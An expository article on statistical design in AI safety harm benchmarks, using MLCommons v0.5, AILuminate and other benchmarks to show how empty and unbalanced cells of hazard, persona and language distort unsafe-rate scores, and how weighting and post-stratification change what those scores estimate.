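# Empty and unbalanced cells in factorial designs for AI safety benchmarks

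## A harm benchmark as a table of crossed conditions

A harm benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system responds harmfully to a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for help with a scam or remarks that invite agreement with a hateful view. The benchmark's builders send each prompt to the model under test, record the response, and have an evaluator label it as acceptable or as violating the benchmark's standard. The evaluator can be a human annotator, but builders usually use another language model because there are tens of thousands of responses to label. The model's unsafe rate is the share of its responses labeled as violating. Developers quote these rates when they release a model, and auditors and regulators also use them.

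In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on a share of this kind, the proportion of responses that fall on one side of a yes-or-no judgment. They advise builders to call the result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", which may lead readers to assume that the number also holds in real use.

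An unsafe rate depends on the evaluator as well as the model and the prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five benchmarks into prompts and scoring procedures, then used every procedure to score 13 open models' responses to every set of prompts. For the same responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the unsafe rate was 97% under that benchmark's own scorer, about 45% under StrongREJECT's and about 12% under JailbreakBench's. Rewording the evaluator's instructions without changing their meaning can also move a harmful rate by more than 20 percentage points, according to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026). Even with a fixed evaluator, the score depends on the make-up of the prompt set, including which combinations of conditions are empty or have unequal numbers of prompts.

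### Factors, levels and cells

Benchmark builders usually tag their prompts by hazard (the kind of harm at stake), persona (the kind of user the prompt imitates), style and language. Each of these features is a factor, and each of its values is a level. For example, fraud is a level of hazard and Hindi is a level of language. A cell is one combination of levels, such as fraud, malicious user, direct question and Hindi. Statisticians call this arrangement a factorial design. The full version crosses every level of each factor with every level of the others, and a cell is empty if the benchmark contains no prompts for it.

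A design is balanced when every cell holds the same number of prompts. The companion-chatbot test in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) was balanced. It had 12 combinations of persona and crisis stage, 8 platform configurations and 960 trials, or ten trials for each combination on each platform. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages, is balanced across languages but not across categories. It has 500 prompts in each of 12 languages, but within a language the nine categories range from 45 prompts to 125. OpenAI's safety prompts in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) are tagged by harm category and user intent, and more than half fall in a single category, "illicit".

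A small table is enough to define the remaining terms. Its rates are invented for illustration, and each of its four cells holds 100 prompts.

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Hate | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Marginal score | 3% | 15% | 9% |

A marginal score is the score for one level of a factor, averaged over the other factors. Here the marginal score for hate is 12%, the average of 4% and 20%. The main effect of a factor with two levels is the difference between its two marginal scores. The main effect of persona is 12 points (15 minus 3), and the main effect of hazard is 6 points (12 minus 6).

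Two factors interact when the difference between the levels of one changes with the level of the other. Moving from a typical to a malicious user adds 8 points under fraud and 16 under hate, so the table contains an interaction of 8 points, and the main effect of 12 is not the increase for either hazard. On a ratio scale, however, there is no interaction, because the malicious rate is five times the typical rate in both rows. Whether two factors interact therefore depends partly on the scale, which complicates predicting a cell from its neighbours.

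Some safety studies can fill every cell of the table with little effort. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) crosses eight families of system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) with three levels of clarity and three variants, for 72 configurations, and keeps the user's query the same throughout. Software can produce every such combination. Crossing hazard with persona takes more work, because somebody has to think of, write and check prompts for each new combination.

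Persona comparisons in a harm benchmark are also loosely controlled. A malicious user's prompt about fraud usually differs from a typical user's in wording and somewhat in subject. The "effect of persona" is then a difference between two sets of prompts, and part of it may come from topic or wording.

### Notation

Write *n* for the number of prompts in a cell, *p* for the cell's unsafe rate and *w* for the weight that an analyst gives the cell. If the model answers each prompt once and the evaluator marks *u* of the answers as unsafe, then *p* = *u*/*n*. A score is a weighted sum over cells:

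score = Σ *w* × *p*, where the weights add up to 1.

In the invented table, a weight of ¼ on each cell gives an overall score of ¼ × (2% + 10% + 4% + 20%) = 9%, shown in the corner. The marginal score for hate uses the same formula, with a weight of ½ on each of the two hate cells and 0 on the others.

Most scores in use set *w* in one of two ways. The pooled score uses *w* = *n*/*N*, where *N* is the total number of prompts in all cells, and equals all unsafe responses divided by all responses. The equal-weight score uses *w* = 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of cells, and equals the plain average of the cell rates. In a balanced design, *n*/*N* equals 1/*K* in every cell, so the two scores are the same, which is a large part of the advantage of balance. An analyst can also fix target weights in advance to represent a stated population of users or a stated purpose.

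*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) uses the pooled formula for a benchmark of 12 hazards and two personas. Each of its two datasets has 1,000 prompts per hazard, and suppliers had to spread prompts evenly over hazards and personas, so equal weights would give nearly the same result.

The formula does not work for an empty cell. When *n* = 0, the rate *p* is 0/0, which is undefined, so the analyst must either give the cell a weight of zero or get a value for *p* from another source.

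### The MLCommons v0.5 benchmark

AILuminate's predecessor has a far less even table. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics known for its tests of computing speed, released v0.5 of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented it as a proof of concept, told readers not to use it to assess the safety of any system, and anonymised the 13 models they tested. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes it as state of the art for its day, with known problems that its developers had listed themselves. AILuminate has since replaced it. MLCommons now offers over 24,000 prompts per language, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes frontier models' AILuminate grades. v0.5 is still a useful example because the 2024 paper reports the number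 of prompts in every cell.

The benchmark uses three personas. The typical user means no harm but may stray into a dangerous subject. The malicious user wants to hurt others and asks basic questions about how to do it, without using tricks to get around a model's safeguards. The vulnerable user is at risk of hurting themselves.

Experts first wrote 725 sentence fragments, such as "run an online scam". Each fragment is a seed, which is an original sentence or idea used to make several prompts. The experts then put the fragments into 32 templates, so that one fragment could become a question about how to do the act, a request for approval or a confession of having tried it. This produced 43,090 prompts.

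| Hazard (largest first) | Malicious user | Typical user | Vulnerable user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 26,530 | 720 | NA | 27,250 |
| Violent crimes | 4,390 | 720 | NA | 5,110 |
| Non-violent crimes | 1,810 | 720 | NA | 2,530 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 1,570 | 720 | NA | 2,290 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1,330 | 720 | NA | 2,050 |
| Sex-related crimes | 1,330 | 720 | NA | 2,050 |
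| Suicide and self-harm | NA | 720 | 1,090 | 1,810 |
| Total | 36,960 | 5,040 | 1,090 | 43,090 |

Seven hazards and three personas make 21 cells. Fourteen contain prompts, and the other seven are marked NA because, as Vidgen and colleagues explain, they did not cross every persona with every hazard. The filled cells range from 720 to 26,530 prompts. The typical-user column is balanced because each hazard has the same number of fragments and uses the same templates. The malicious column is highly unbalanced. Hate and child sexual exploitation each started with 50 malicious activities and 15 malicious viewpoints, but the hate templates were repeated with the names of different protected groups. As a result, the malicious hate cell has about twenty times as many prompts as the one for child sexual exploitation and makes up 62% of the benchmark.

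The typical user is the only persona that appears under all seven hazards. The vulnerable persona appears only under suicide and self-harm, the one hazard where the malicious persona is absent. If a model has a higher unsafe rate for vulnerable users than for malicious ones, it is therefore impossible to tell from the table whether the persona or the hazard explains the difference, no matter how many prompts the cells contain.

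The printed table also leaves out interaction type. The templates correspond to 13 types of interaction, and Vidgen and colleagues used the same 13 for each persona. Crossing hazard, persona and interaction type gives 273 combinations, of which 182 contain prompts and 91 are empty. Adding languages would multiply the count again. v0.5 was in English only, but Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages. With ten languages, the 273 combinations become 2,730, and 43,090 prompts spread evenly over them would leave about 16 in each. Four ordinary factors are enough to spread a large set of prompts thinly, so some unevenness is hard to avoid.

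In v0.5, *p* was measured with LlamaGuard, an open safety filter built on a language model, which flagged 27,045 of the 560,170 responses from the 13 models, or 4.8%. Three human annotators checked 660 flagged responses and 660 unflagged ones. By majority vote, they found 358 of the flagged responses (54%) and 88 of the unflagged ones (13%) unsafe. If those proportions held for all the responses, the human-judged unsafe rate would be near 15%, about three times the evaluator's figure. This calculation is rough because the sample was spread over hazards and models instead of drawn at random. Still, it is a reason to read every *p* as a rate according to a particular evaluator.

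The uneven persona counts matter because Vidgen and colleagues report that many models responded unsafely more often to malicious and vulnerable users than to typical ones, a pattern that held under most hazards. Each hazard's score is the percentage of unsafe responses to all its prompts, regardless of persona. Malicious users account for 97% of the prompts behind the hate score, 65% of those behind the score for sex-related crimes, and none of those behind the score for suicide and self-harm.

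Unequal and missing cells raise three questions. The first is what a category score estimates when its cells are unequal, and for which mixture of users. The second is whether an analyst can fill the missing cells from those that have data, and under what assumptions, or should report them as blank. The third is which comparisons remain valid. Two models that have answered the same 43,090 prompts have the same missing cells, so a comparison between them may be valid even when a comparison between two hazards or two personas is not.

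## Finding and classifying empty and thin cells

Vidgen and colleagues printed their prompt counts by hazard and persona, so the seven gaps in v0.5 are visible at a glance. For many other benchmarks, an analyst has to build that table from the labels on the prompts. The audit has four steps:

1. Count the prompts for every pair of factors, then for all the factors together.
2. Repeat the counts with seeds in place of prompts.
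3. Record a cause for every empty cell and for every cell that has lost prompts.
4. Count the scored responses in each cell, separately for each model.

### Counting prompts

The audit starts with pairs of factors because their tables are small, and one empty cell in a pair table can explain many in the full table. The three factors in v0.5 (hazard, persona and interaction type) make three pair tables. The two that include interaction type have no empty cells. The hazard-by-persona table has seven, and each leaves 13 cells empty in the full table, one for each interaction type. These seven account for all 91 empty cells in the full table, so the auditor only has to explain the seven.

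The full table is still necessary, because a design can have many empty cells even when every pair table is complete. Suppose a benchmark has two hazards (fraud and hate), two personas (typical and malicious) and two styles (direct question and role-play). Its builders write prompts for only four combinations: fraud, typical, direct; fraud, malicious, role-play; hate, typical, role-play; and hate, malicious, direct. Every pair of levels from different factors occurs, but half of the eight cells are empty. An effect of style in this design would be indistinguishable from an interaction between hazard and persona.

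The same counts reveal thin cells. Fine taxonomies produce many of them. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for example, has 5,694 prompts for 314 risk categories, which come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies and are grouped into broader levels. Language models and human editors produced 1,873 base prompts, then reworded them in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority, making about three versions of each.

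| Division of the 5,694 prompts | Cells | Average prompts per cell | Effect of one response on the cell's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-2 categories | 16 | 356 | 0.3 points |
| Level-3 categories | 45 | 127 | 0.8 points |
| Level-4 categories | 314 | 18 | 5.5 points |
| Level-4 categories by version | 942 | 6 | 17 points |

Whether the benchmark's cells are thin therefore depends on the level of analysis. Zeng and colleagues draw conclusions at the finest level, reporting, for example, that Gemini 1.5 Pro is good at refusing to make automated decisions about people in general but weaker at refusing decisions about eligibility for education. If that category has about 18 prompts, a difference of 11 percentage points amounts to two responses.

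Thin cells can still support a broader comparison when pooled. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in English and five other languages, with 50 standard and 25 contextual prompts in each. For the contextual prompts, the uncertainty intervals have upper bounds of 30% to 43%, and the note advises against relying on any single percentage. It relies instead on the pooled result of 35 unsafe responses to 375 non-English prompts, compared with none to 75 English prompts.

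### Counting seeds

Prompts made from one seed tend to succeed or fail together, so a cell with thousands of prompts may contain much less information than the same number of independent prompts would. A later section calculates how much this reduces precision. The audit only has to record the number of seeds, which is easy in v0.5 because every prompt is labeled with its template and sentence fragment.

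| Cell in v0.5 | Fragments | Prompts | Prompts per fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, malicious user | 65 | 26,530 | 408 |
| Violent crimes, malicious user | 70 | 4,390 | 63 |
| Non-violent crimes, malicious user | 85 | 1,810 | 21 |
| Hate, typical user | 35 | 720 | 21 |
| Suicide and self-harm, vulnerable user | 55 | 1,090 | 20 |

The malicious hate cell has 37 times as many prompts as the typical cell but fewer than twice as many fragments. Its prompts make up 62% of the benchmark but come from 9% of the fragments.

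The difference comes from the templates. Of the 32 templates, 24 turn an activity into a prompt and eight do the same for a viewpoint. Under hate with a typical user, 25 activities in 24 templates make 600 prompts, and viewpoints add 120, for 720 in total. With a malicious user, 50 activities in 24 templates would make 1,200, and the repetition for protected groups accounts for the rest. One template, in which the user admits to a past act, produced 1,250 prompts from 50 activities, an average of 25 versions of each. The extra prompts test whether a model treats groups differently, but they add very little variety in what the user wants to do.

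This repetition also changed the mix of interaction types. The builders did not repeat the viewpoint templates for each group, so viewpoints make up 120 of the 720 hate prompts from typical users (17%) but 120 of the 26,530 from malicious users (0.5%). Comparing the two personas within hate therefore partly compares different kinds of request, even though both cells contain all 13 interaction types.

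### Confounded factors

Two factors are confounded when the mix of one factor's levels differs across the levels of the other. An auditor checks for this by converting each pair table to percentages. In v0.5, hate prompts make up 72% of malicious-user prompts (26,530 of 36,960) but 14% of typical-user prompts (720 of 5,040).

This can distort a persona score even when persona has no effect. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 10% of hate prompts and 2% of all others, whoever the user is. The pooled score would be 7.7% for malicious users and 3.1% for typical users, because hate prompts make up a much larger share of the malicious users' prompts.

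The analyst can remove this distortion by comparing typical and malicious users within each of the six hazards that have both. The analyst cannot compare malicious and vulnerable users this way, because the vulnerable users' prompts all concern suicide or self-harm.

### Designs balanced by quota

Builders can prevent most of this by setting quotas before anyone writes a prompt. In AILuminate v1.0, the even quotas give each dataset of 12,000 prompts about 500 for each combination of hazard and persona, about 167 from each of three suppliers. A supplier's writing habits therefore affect all hazards and both personas about equally.

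The gaps in v0.5 disappeared partly because the personas changed. Ghosh and colleagues define a naive user as one who asks for hazardous content straightforwardly, and a knowledgeable user as one who has a basic grasp of AI safeguards and may offer a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Every hazard can have both personas under these definitions, but the persona label no longer separates malicious users from vulnerable ones, because either persona can be malicious or vulnerable.

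Balancing the listed factors also leaves unlisted ones free to vary. MLCommons encouraged suppliers to label tense, grammatical person, ambiguity and rhetorical or tactical style, but did not require it. The quotas could be met even if most fraud prompts were blunt questions and most hate prompts were role-play. The two personas differ in style by definition, so the effect of persona on scores cannot be separated from the effect of plain versus disguised requests. Outsiders can check only part of this, because the official dataset is confidential and the public sample has 1,200 prompts, a tenth of the practice set. If the sample keeps the same proportions, that is about 50 prompts for each combination of hazard and persona.

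*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller benchmark that is exactly balanced. It tests whether changing one safety-relevant fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload, changes what an AI agent does. The 300 matched pairs cross four kinds of fact with three settings, with 25 pairs in each of the 12 cells. But the pairs come from only 43 families of templates, about seven pairs per family. Chen and colleagues therefore resampled whole families instead of single pairs, and repeated the analysis with each family left out in turn. Their main conclusions held, and the only effect that changed sign was already close to zero.

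### Four causes of missing data

A count of zero looks the same whatever produced it, but the cause determines what an analyst may do next.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What it permits later |
|---|---|---|
| Structural gap | The stated scope or definitions exclude the combination | Leave the cell out of every average, and say so |
| Combination nobody wrote | The combination makes sense and is in scope, but never had prompts | Report it as unknown, predict it under stated assumptions, or write prompts for it |
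| Prompts lost in preparation | An earlier version of the data has prompts for the cell | Restore or repair them, and compare them with those that survived |
| Missing response | The prompt exists, but one model has no scored answer to it | Run the prompt again, calculate the best and worst cases, or impute the result |

**Structural gaps.** Six of the seven gaps exist because Vidgen and colleagues limited their vulnerable persona to people at risk of suicide and self-harm. These gaps are structural only in that version of the benchmark. A vulnerable person can also be the target of a fraud, and a version with a wider persona would have to class that cell as unwritten. The seventh gap, a malicious user under suicide and self-harm, is harder to call structural. Someone might ask how to push another person towards self-harm, and the definitions of the hazard and the persona do not rule this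 out. Without a stated reason for the omission, an auditor should class the cell as unwritten.

Some factors cannot be crossed. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 harm subcategories for each country, derived from that country's institutions, platforms and laws. A table of all subcategories by all countries would be mostly empty, and should be, because many of these harms have no counterpart elsewhere. Comparisons between countries have to use broader categories.

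**Combinations nobody wrote** can be missing from the tables altogether if no label exists for them. The v0.5 builders wanted each prompt to fit exactly one hazard, so they wrote no prompts about terrorists seeking indiscriminate weapons, although they note that much of that hazard is related to terrorism. The weapons row looks complete despite this gap. To find such gaps, an auditor has to list plausible combinations from knowledge of the hazard and then search the prompts for them.

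Translated benchmarks have a similar gap. *XL-SafetyBench* points out that they inherit the harm structure of their English source, so they have no prompts for harms specific to the new language's speakers. MLCommons tried to correct this for Hindi by commissioning the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech, which worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to produce 1,000 prompts for hate and 1,000 for sex-related crimes. An audit that separated these from the core suppliers' Hindi prompts would find prompts of this kind for only two of the 12 hazards.

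Quality control during prompt preparation can empty a cell that was well filled at the start. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into two parts, the instruction and the harmful content, and put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine versions of every request. They kept a request only if language models agreed on where its parts began and ended and all nine versions then passed automatic checks.

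| Source group | Sampled | Parts agreed | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| Chemical and biological | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 25 | 20 |
| Cybercrime | 48 | 40 | 39 |
| Harassment | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| All eight groups | 300 | 245 | 190 |

The losses have different explanations. A language model checked whether each version kept the intent of the original request, and it rejected 207 of the 252 copyright versions, including 24 of the 28 still in their original English wording. Translation cannot explain those 24 rejections, so the checker was probably at fault. In the chemical and biological group, the checker often returned an empty reply, perhaps because the subject triggered its safeguards. The 14 requests that dropped out of that group had 105 missing verdicts in total.

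Each of the nine language versions has exactly 190 harmful prompts, so a count by language would show none of this. Keeping a prompt only if all nine versions survived made the languages comparable but, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, changed the population that the results describe. That change is visible only in the counts from each stage.

Equal counts also hide an earlier loss in *All Languages Matter* (2023). The paper removed sentences tied to Chinese culture from a Chinese source, collected 200 prompts for each safety issue, and had them translated into nine other languages. No cell is thin, but all of them, including the Chinese ones, lack harms that depend on Chinese culture.

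**Missing responses** differ between models, so the auditor needs to count them separately for each model. In v0.5 none are missing, because the 13 models gave exactly 13 responses per prompt. For the human check of the evaluator, Vidgen and colleagues wanted ten flagged responses for each combination of model and hazard, or 910 in total, but some combinations had fewer than ten, so they had only 660. They judged this sample too small to measure the evaluator's accuracy for single hazards or models.

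Technical settings can cause losses that vary by cell. Zhou and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) cut short 10% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, and that this share varied by 6.8 percentage points across the nine versions. A limit of 4,096 reduced the overall share to 0.8%. The model also returned 18 empty responses, two of which the provider had blocked. Ten of the 18 were in the main analysis. Because each comparison needs both versions of a request, the model's two comparisons shrank from 190 requests to 188 and 187.

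When few responses are missing, a simple check can show whether they matter. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues expected 900 responses in each of 48 cells and got them in all but one, which had 898. They counted the two unusable responses first as one outcome and then as the other, and no estimated effect changed by more than 0.17 points.

Evaluators need to decide how to classify blocked responses before the test begins. If the benchmark assesses the whole product, a response blocked by a content filter counts as safe because the filter is part of the product. If it assesses the model alone, the response is missing. Filters are likely to stop the most dangerous exchanges, so the missing results may differ from the rest, and imputation should account for this.

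### An audit of a multilingual benchmark

*IndicSafe*, the test of South Asian languages, crosses nine categories with 12 languages, and none of the resulting 108 cells is empty. The smallest cell has 45 prompts, so changing one response moves its rate by 2.2 percentage points.

Researchers wrote the prompts in English and native speakers translated them into every language, so the 540 prompts on political manipulation are 45 seeds in 12 versions. This works well for comparing languages, because each language has the same seeds. For comparing categories, the extra languages add much less than the count of 540 suggests.

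The list of categories also combines two factors. Seven of the nine categories are kinds of harm, such as religious hate or health misinformation. The other two, "harmless control" and "tricky or ambiguous", are types of prompt. The published table gives no topic for the 125 control prompts in each language. To find out whether a model refuses harmless questions about religion more often than harmless questions about health, an analyst would have to read those prompts and label them by topic. Some of the resulting cells could well be thin or empty.

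Reviewers checked between 50 and 100 of the 500 prompts in each language, and the team flagged or replaced those with problems. Every language still has 500 prompts at the end, so the final table cannot show how many changed or in which categories. An auditor would need the replacement log, because a replaced prompt may no longer match its counterparts in the other 11 languages.

The last step makes the largest difference. The team collected 60,000 responses from ten models, and the evaluator labelled 12.4% of them ambiguous. The share was almost 30% for one model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which also had an unsafe rate of 49.5%. If an analyst discards the ambiguous responses as unscored, Qwen's unsafe rate rises to about 70%. If all of them were unsafe, the rate would be close to 80%. The team also limited responses to 200 tokens. Zhou and colleagues saw one response in ten cut short at a much higher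 limit, so an auditor should also count truncated answers in each language.

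## What a category score estimates, and how the choice of weights changes it

An audit produces a prompt count and an unsafe rate for each cell. A category score combines several of those rates into one number, which requires weights. Many benchmark builders never choose the weights and report the pooled score, which weights each cell by the number of prompts they happened to write for it.

### What the pooled score estimates

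For one hazard with several personas, the pooled score is Σ (*n*/*N*) × *p*, where *N* now counts only the prompts under that hazard. Suppose the prompts in each cell are a fair sample of everything people might ask in that combination, and let π be the model's unsafe rate over all those possible prompts. On average *p* equals π, so the pooled score averages Σ (*n*/*N*) × π. This is the unsafe rate for requests with the benchmark's mix of personas. It is the rate for actual users only if they have that mix.

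Writing more prompts does not solve the problem. Doubling the number of prompts in every cell makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates, while adding prompts to only one cell changes what it estimates.

The prompt counts in MLCommons v0.5 show how large the effect can be. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 0.5% of prompts from typical users and 4% of prompts from malicious users in every hazard category. The pooled score is then (720 × 0.5% + 26,530 × 4%) / 27,250 = 3.9% for hate and (720 × 0.5% + 1,330 × 4%) / 2,050 = 2.8% for child sexual exploitation.

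| Hazard in v0.5 | Malicious share of prompts | Pooled score (illustrative rates) | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 97% | 3.9% | 2.25% |
| Violent crimes | 86% | 3.5% | 2.25% |
| Non-violent crimes | 72% | 3.0% | 2.25% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 69% | 2.9% | 2.25% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 65% | 2.8% | 2.25% |
| Sex-related crimes | 65% | 2.8% | 2.25% |

The model behaves identically on hate and child sexual exploitation. In the pooled column, it appears about 40% more likely to respond unsafely on hate because the builders repeated the hate templates for each protected group.

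With two personas, the score is a straight line in the malicious share *s*:

score = typical rate + *s* × (malicious rate − typical rate).

In this example, the pooled score is 0.5% plus 3.5 points times *s*, the share of prompts that are malicious. If MLCommons had written another 1,000 malicious prompts about child sexual exploitation, *s* would have risen from 65% to 76% and the score from 2.8% to 3.2%, with no change in the model. The gap between the pooled and equal-weight scores is (*s* − ½) × (malicious rate − typical rate). It is zero if the two cells are the same size or if the model has the same rate for both kinds of user.

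### Weights in the published v0.5 results

Vidgen and colleagues report strong differences between personas for many of the 13 models, so the hazard scores in v0.5 depend partly on the mix of personas. The 3.5-point gap above is invented, but its direction matches their finding.

The benchmark's grades remove some of this dependence. A model's grade for a hazard usually comes from dividing its unsafe rate by a reference model's rate on the same prompts, so both rates weight the personas the same way. If the model's unsafe rate is twice the reference's for every persona, the ratio is 2 under any weights.

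The mix of personas still matters if a model is worse than the reference model with only one of them. Suppose the reference model has illustrative unsafe response rates of 0.5% with typical users and 4% with malicious users, and another model has rates of 2% and 4%. The second model is four times as unsafe with typical users. Its pooled score is 1.19 times the reference model's for child sexual exploitation, but only 1.01 times for hate, where the prompts from malicious users almost completely hide the weakness.

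One grade, "low risk", has a fixed limit instead. A model earns it on a hazard if at most 0.1% of its responses are unsafe. Suppose a model never responds unsafely to typical users but responds unsafely to 0.12% of malicious prompts on every hazard. It would pass on child sexual exploitation with a score of 0.08% but fail on hate with a score of 0.12%.

Combining hazard scores into an overall score raises the same question. Vidgen and colleagues report the reference model's unsafe rate for each hazard and an overall rate of 1.2%, but they give no formula for the overall rate. Their weights can be worked out using the prompt counts.

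| Hazard | Reference model's unsafe rate | Weight if pooled | Weight in a plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.3% | 63% | 14% |
| Violent crimes | 0.5% | 12% | 14% |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.7% | 6% | 14% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.3% | 5% | 14% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.9% | 5% | 14% |
| Sex-related crimes | 3.0% | 5% | 14% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.9% | 4% | 14% |
| Overall | 1.2% (printed) | 1.16% | 1.09% |

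The printed overall rate of 1.2% is almost certainly pooled. Pooling gives 1.16%, which rounds to 1.2%. The plain mean of the seven rates is 1.09%, or at most 1.14% after allowing for rounding in the rows, and either would print as 1.1%.

The rows may not all describe the same model, because Vidgen and colleagues tested three candidate reference models and, for each hazard, used the one with the highest unsafe rate. The overall figure may therefore not describe any single model. A plain mean still does not explain that figure, because if each row is the highest of three rates, no candidate's plain mean can exceed the plain mean of the rows.

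The two averages differ by less than a tenth of a point here, but improving a single category can change them by very different amounts. Halving the unsafe rate for hate would lower the pooled score by 0.41 points and the plain mean by 0.09. Halving the much higher rate for sex-related crimes would lower the pooled score by 0.07 points and the plain mean by 0.21. A developer who wanted a better pooled score would therefore work on the hate category, even though the model's worst results are in other categories.

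Vidgen and colleagues used each model's worst grade on any hazard as its overall benchmark grade, rather than an average, so as not to overstate its safety. Five of the 13 models were "high risk" by this rule, although only three had that grade on every hazard. The rule needs no weights, but the overall grade does not change when a model improves only on hazards other than its worst.

### The main choices of weights

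Six sets of weights are in common use or easy to justify. The last two columns apply them to the illustrative rates.

| Weights | How to set them | What the score estimates | Hate | Child sexual exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | By number of prompts | The rate for the benchmark's own mix | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Equal, all cells | The same for every planned persona | The average rate if every persona counts alike | Undefined | Undefined |
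| Equal, filled cells only | The same for every persona that has prompts | The average over whichever personas the benchmark covers | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| Proportional | Each persona's share of the whole benchmark, applied to every hazard | The rate for one common mix, taken from the benchmark | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Target, from usage | Each persona's share of real requests (here an invented 10% malicious) | The rate in a stated population of users | 0.85% | 0.85% |
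| Target, from severity | A judgment of how much harm an unsafe response would do | An index of harm | Depends on the scale | Depends on the scale |

**Equal weights over all cells** give no result for either hazard, because v0.5 has no vulnerable-user prompts for them, so a third of the weight falls on an empty cell. A later section covers what an analyst can say about such a cell.

**Equal weights over filled cells** avoid the problem by dropping the missing persona. A spreadsheet does this without warning when it averages a row that contains blanks. The hate score then averages over typical and malicious users, but the suicide and self-harm score averages over typical and vulnerable users, so the two scores are not comparable.

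**Proportional weights** suit an analyst who wants to compare hazards while keeping the benchmark's overall mix. Across the six hazards with both personas, 36,960 of 41,280 prompts are malicious, or 89.5%. Applying that share to every hazard gives each a score of 3.6%, which correctly shows no difference between them. The score's level has no meaning outside the benchmark, because the 89.5% results from how the builders used their templates.

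**Usage weights** replace the benchmark's mix with that of a real population, such as the adults who used a particular chatbot in a particular month. They are the only weights in the table that can be used to estimate how often a model responds unsafely in use.

**Severity weights** account for some unsafe responses being more harmful than others. Vidgen and colleagues similarly say that grade cutoffs would probably have to differ by hazard, because some hazards, such as child abuse material, carry an extremely high risk. Suppose an analyst counts unsafe responses about weapons and child sexual exploitation five times as much as others, a multiplier invented for this example. The reference model's overall figure falls from 1.1% with equal weights to 0.8%, because the model did comparatively well on those two hazards. The result is no longer a share of responses, so calling it an "unsafe rate"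 would mislead readers. An analyst who knew both usage and severity could multiply them to estimate expected harm per request.

Changing the weights can move a category score by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of weights times the gap between the highest and lowest cell rates. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. For the persona mixes for hate and child sexual exploitation, it is 32.5 percentage points. With the illustrative gap of 3.5 points, the limit is 1.1 points, which is the whole difference between 3.9% and 2.8%. If the limit is only a tenth of a point, the choice of weights matters little.

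### Post-stratification

Post-stratification is the standard survey method for giving a sample the make-up of a known population. In a benchmark it takes three steps:

1. State the target population and find the share of its requests that belongs to each cell.
2. Divide each cell's target share by its share of the benchmark. This is the weight of every prompt in the cell.
3. Average the results with these weights. The answer equals the sum of each cell's rate times its target share.

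Vidgen and colleagues used the method in the human check of their evaluator, LlamaGuard. It agreed with the annotators on 70.4% of a sample in which half the responses were flagged, but only 4.8% of responses in the full set are flagged. Its accuracy was 86.7% on unflagged responses and 54.2% on flagged ones. Reweighting to match the full set gives 95.2% × 86.7% + 4.8% × 54.2% = 85.1%. The paper reports 85.6%, which does not match the result calculated from its own figures. With either figure, reweighting alone raises the estimated accuracy by about 15 points.

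Any such calculation assumes that the analyst knows the population shares and that the items in each cell are representative of that cell in the population. Here the shares are exact, because LlamaGuard had labeled every response, but the second assumption is doubtful. Vidgen and colleagues took at most ten flagged responses per model and hazard, so only 130 of the 660 flagged responses they checked (20%) came from hate prompts, although hate prompts make up 63% of all prompts. If the evaluator is more or less accurate on hate than on other hazards, the 85.1% figure is wrong too.

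Knowing the population shares can be difficult even with excellent official data. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million synthetic profiles of Korean adults with the country's official statistics, using 204 cells defined by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces. The total variation distance between the profiles and the population register ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 percentage points, depending on the month of the register. When the date was held near November 2024 and only the definition of the population changed, for example to include foreign residents, the distance ranged from 0.56 to 1.42 points. The register shifted by 1.6 points in 15 months.

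These distances are small, but they come from a country that counts its residents every month. No comparable register exists for chatbot users, so a benchmark's target weights need a date and a definition of who counts as a user, as the Korean weights do.

Post-stratification was straightforward for Song and Hong. Their smallest cell held 246 profiles, and their weights ran from 0.87 to 1.24, within the range of 0.7 to 1.5 that Korean rules for election polls allow for sex, age group and region. By contrast, weighting the hate prompts in v0.5 to a hypothetical mix of 10% malicious users would multiply each malicious prompt by 0.10 and each typical one by 34. The 720 typical prompts would then carry 90% of the weight, which would reduce precision by an amount calculated in the next section.

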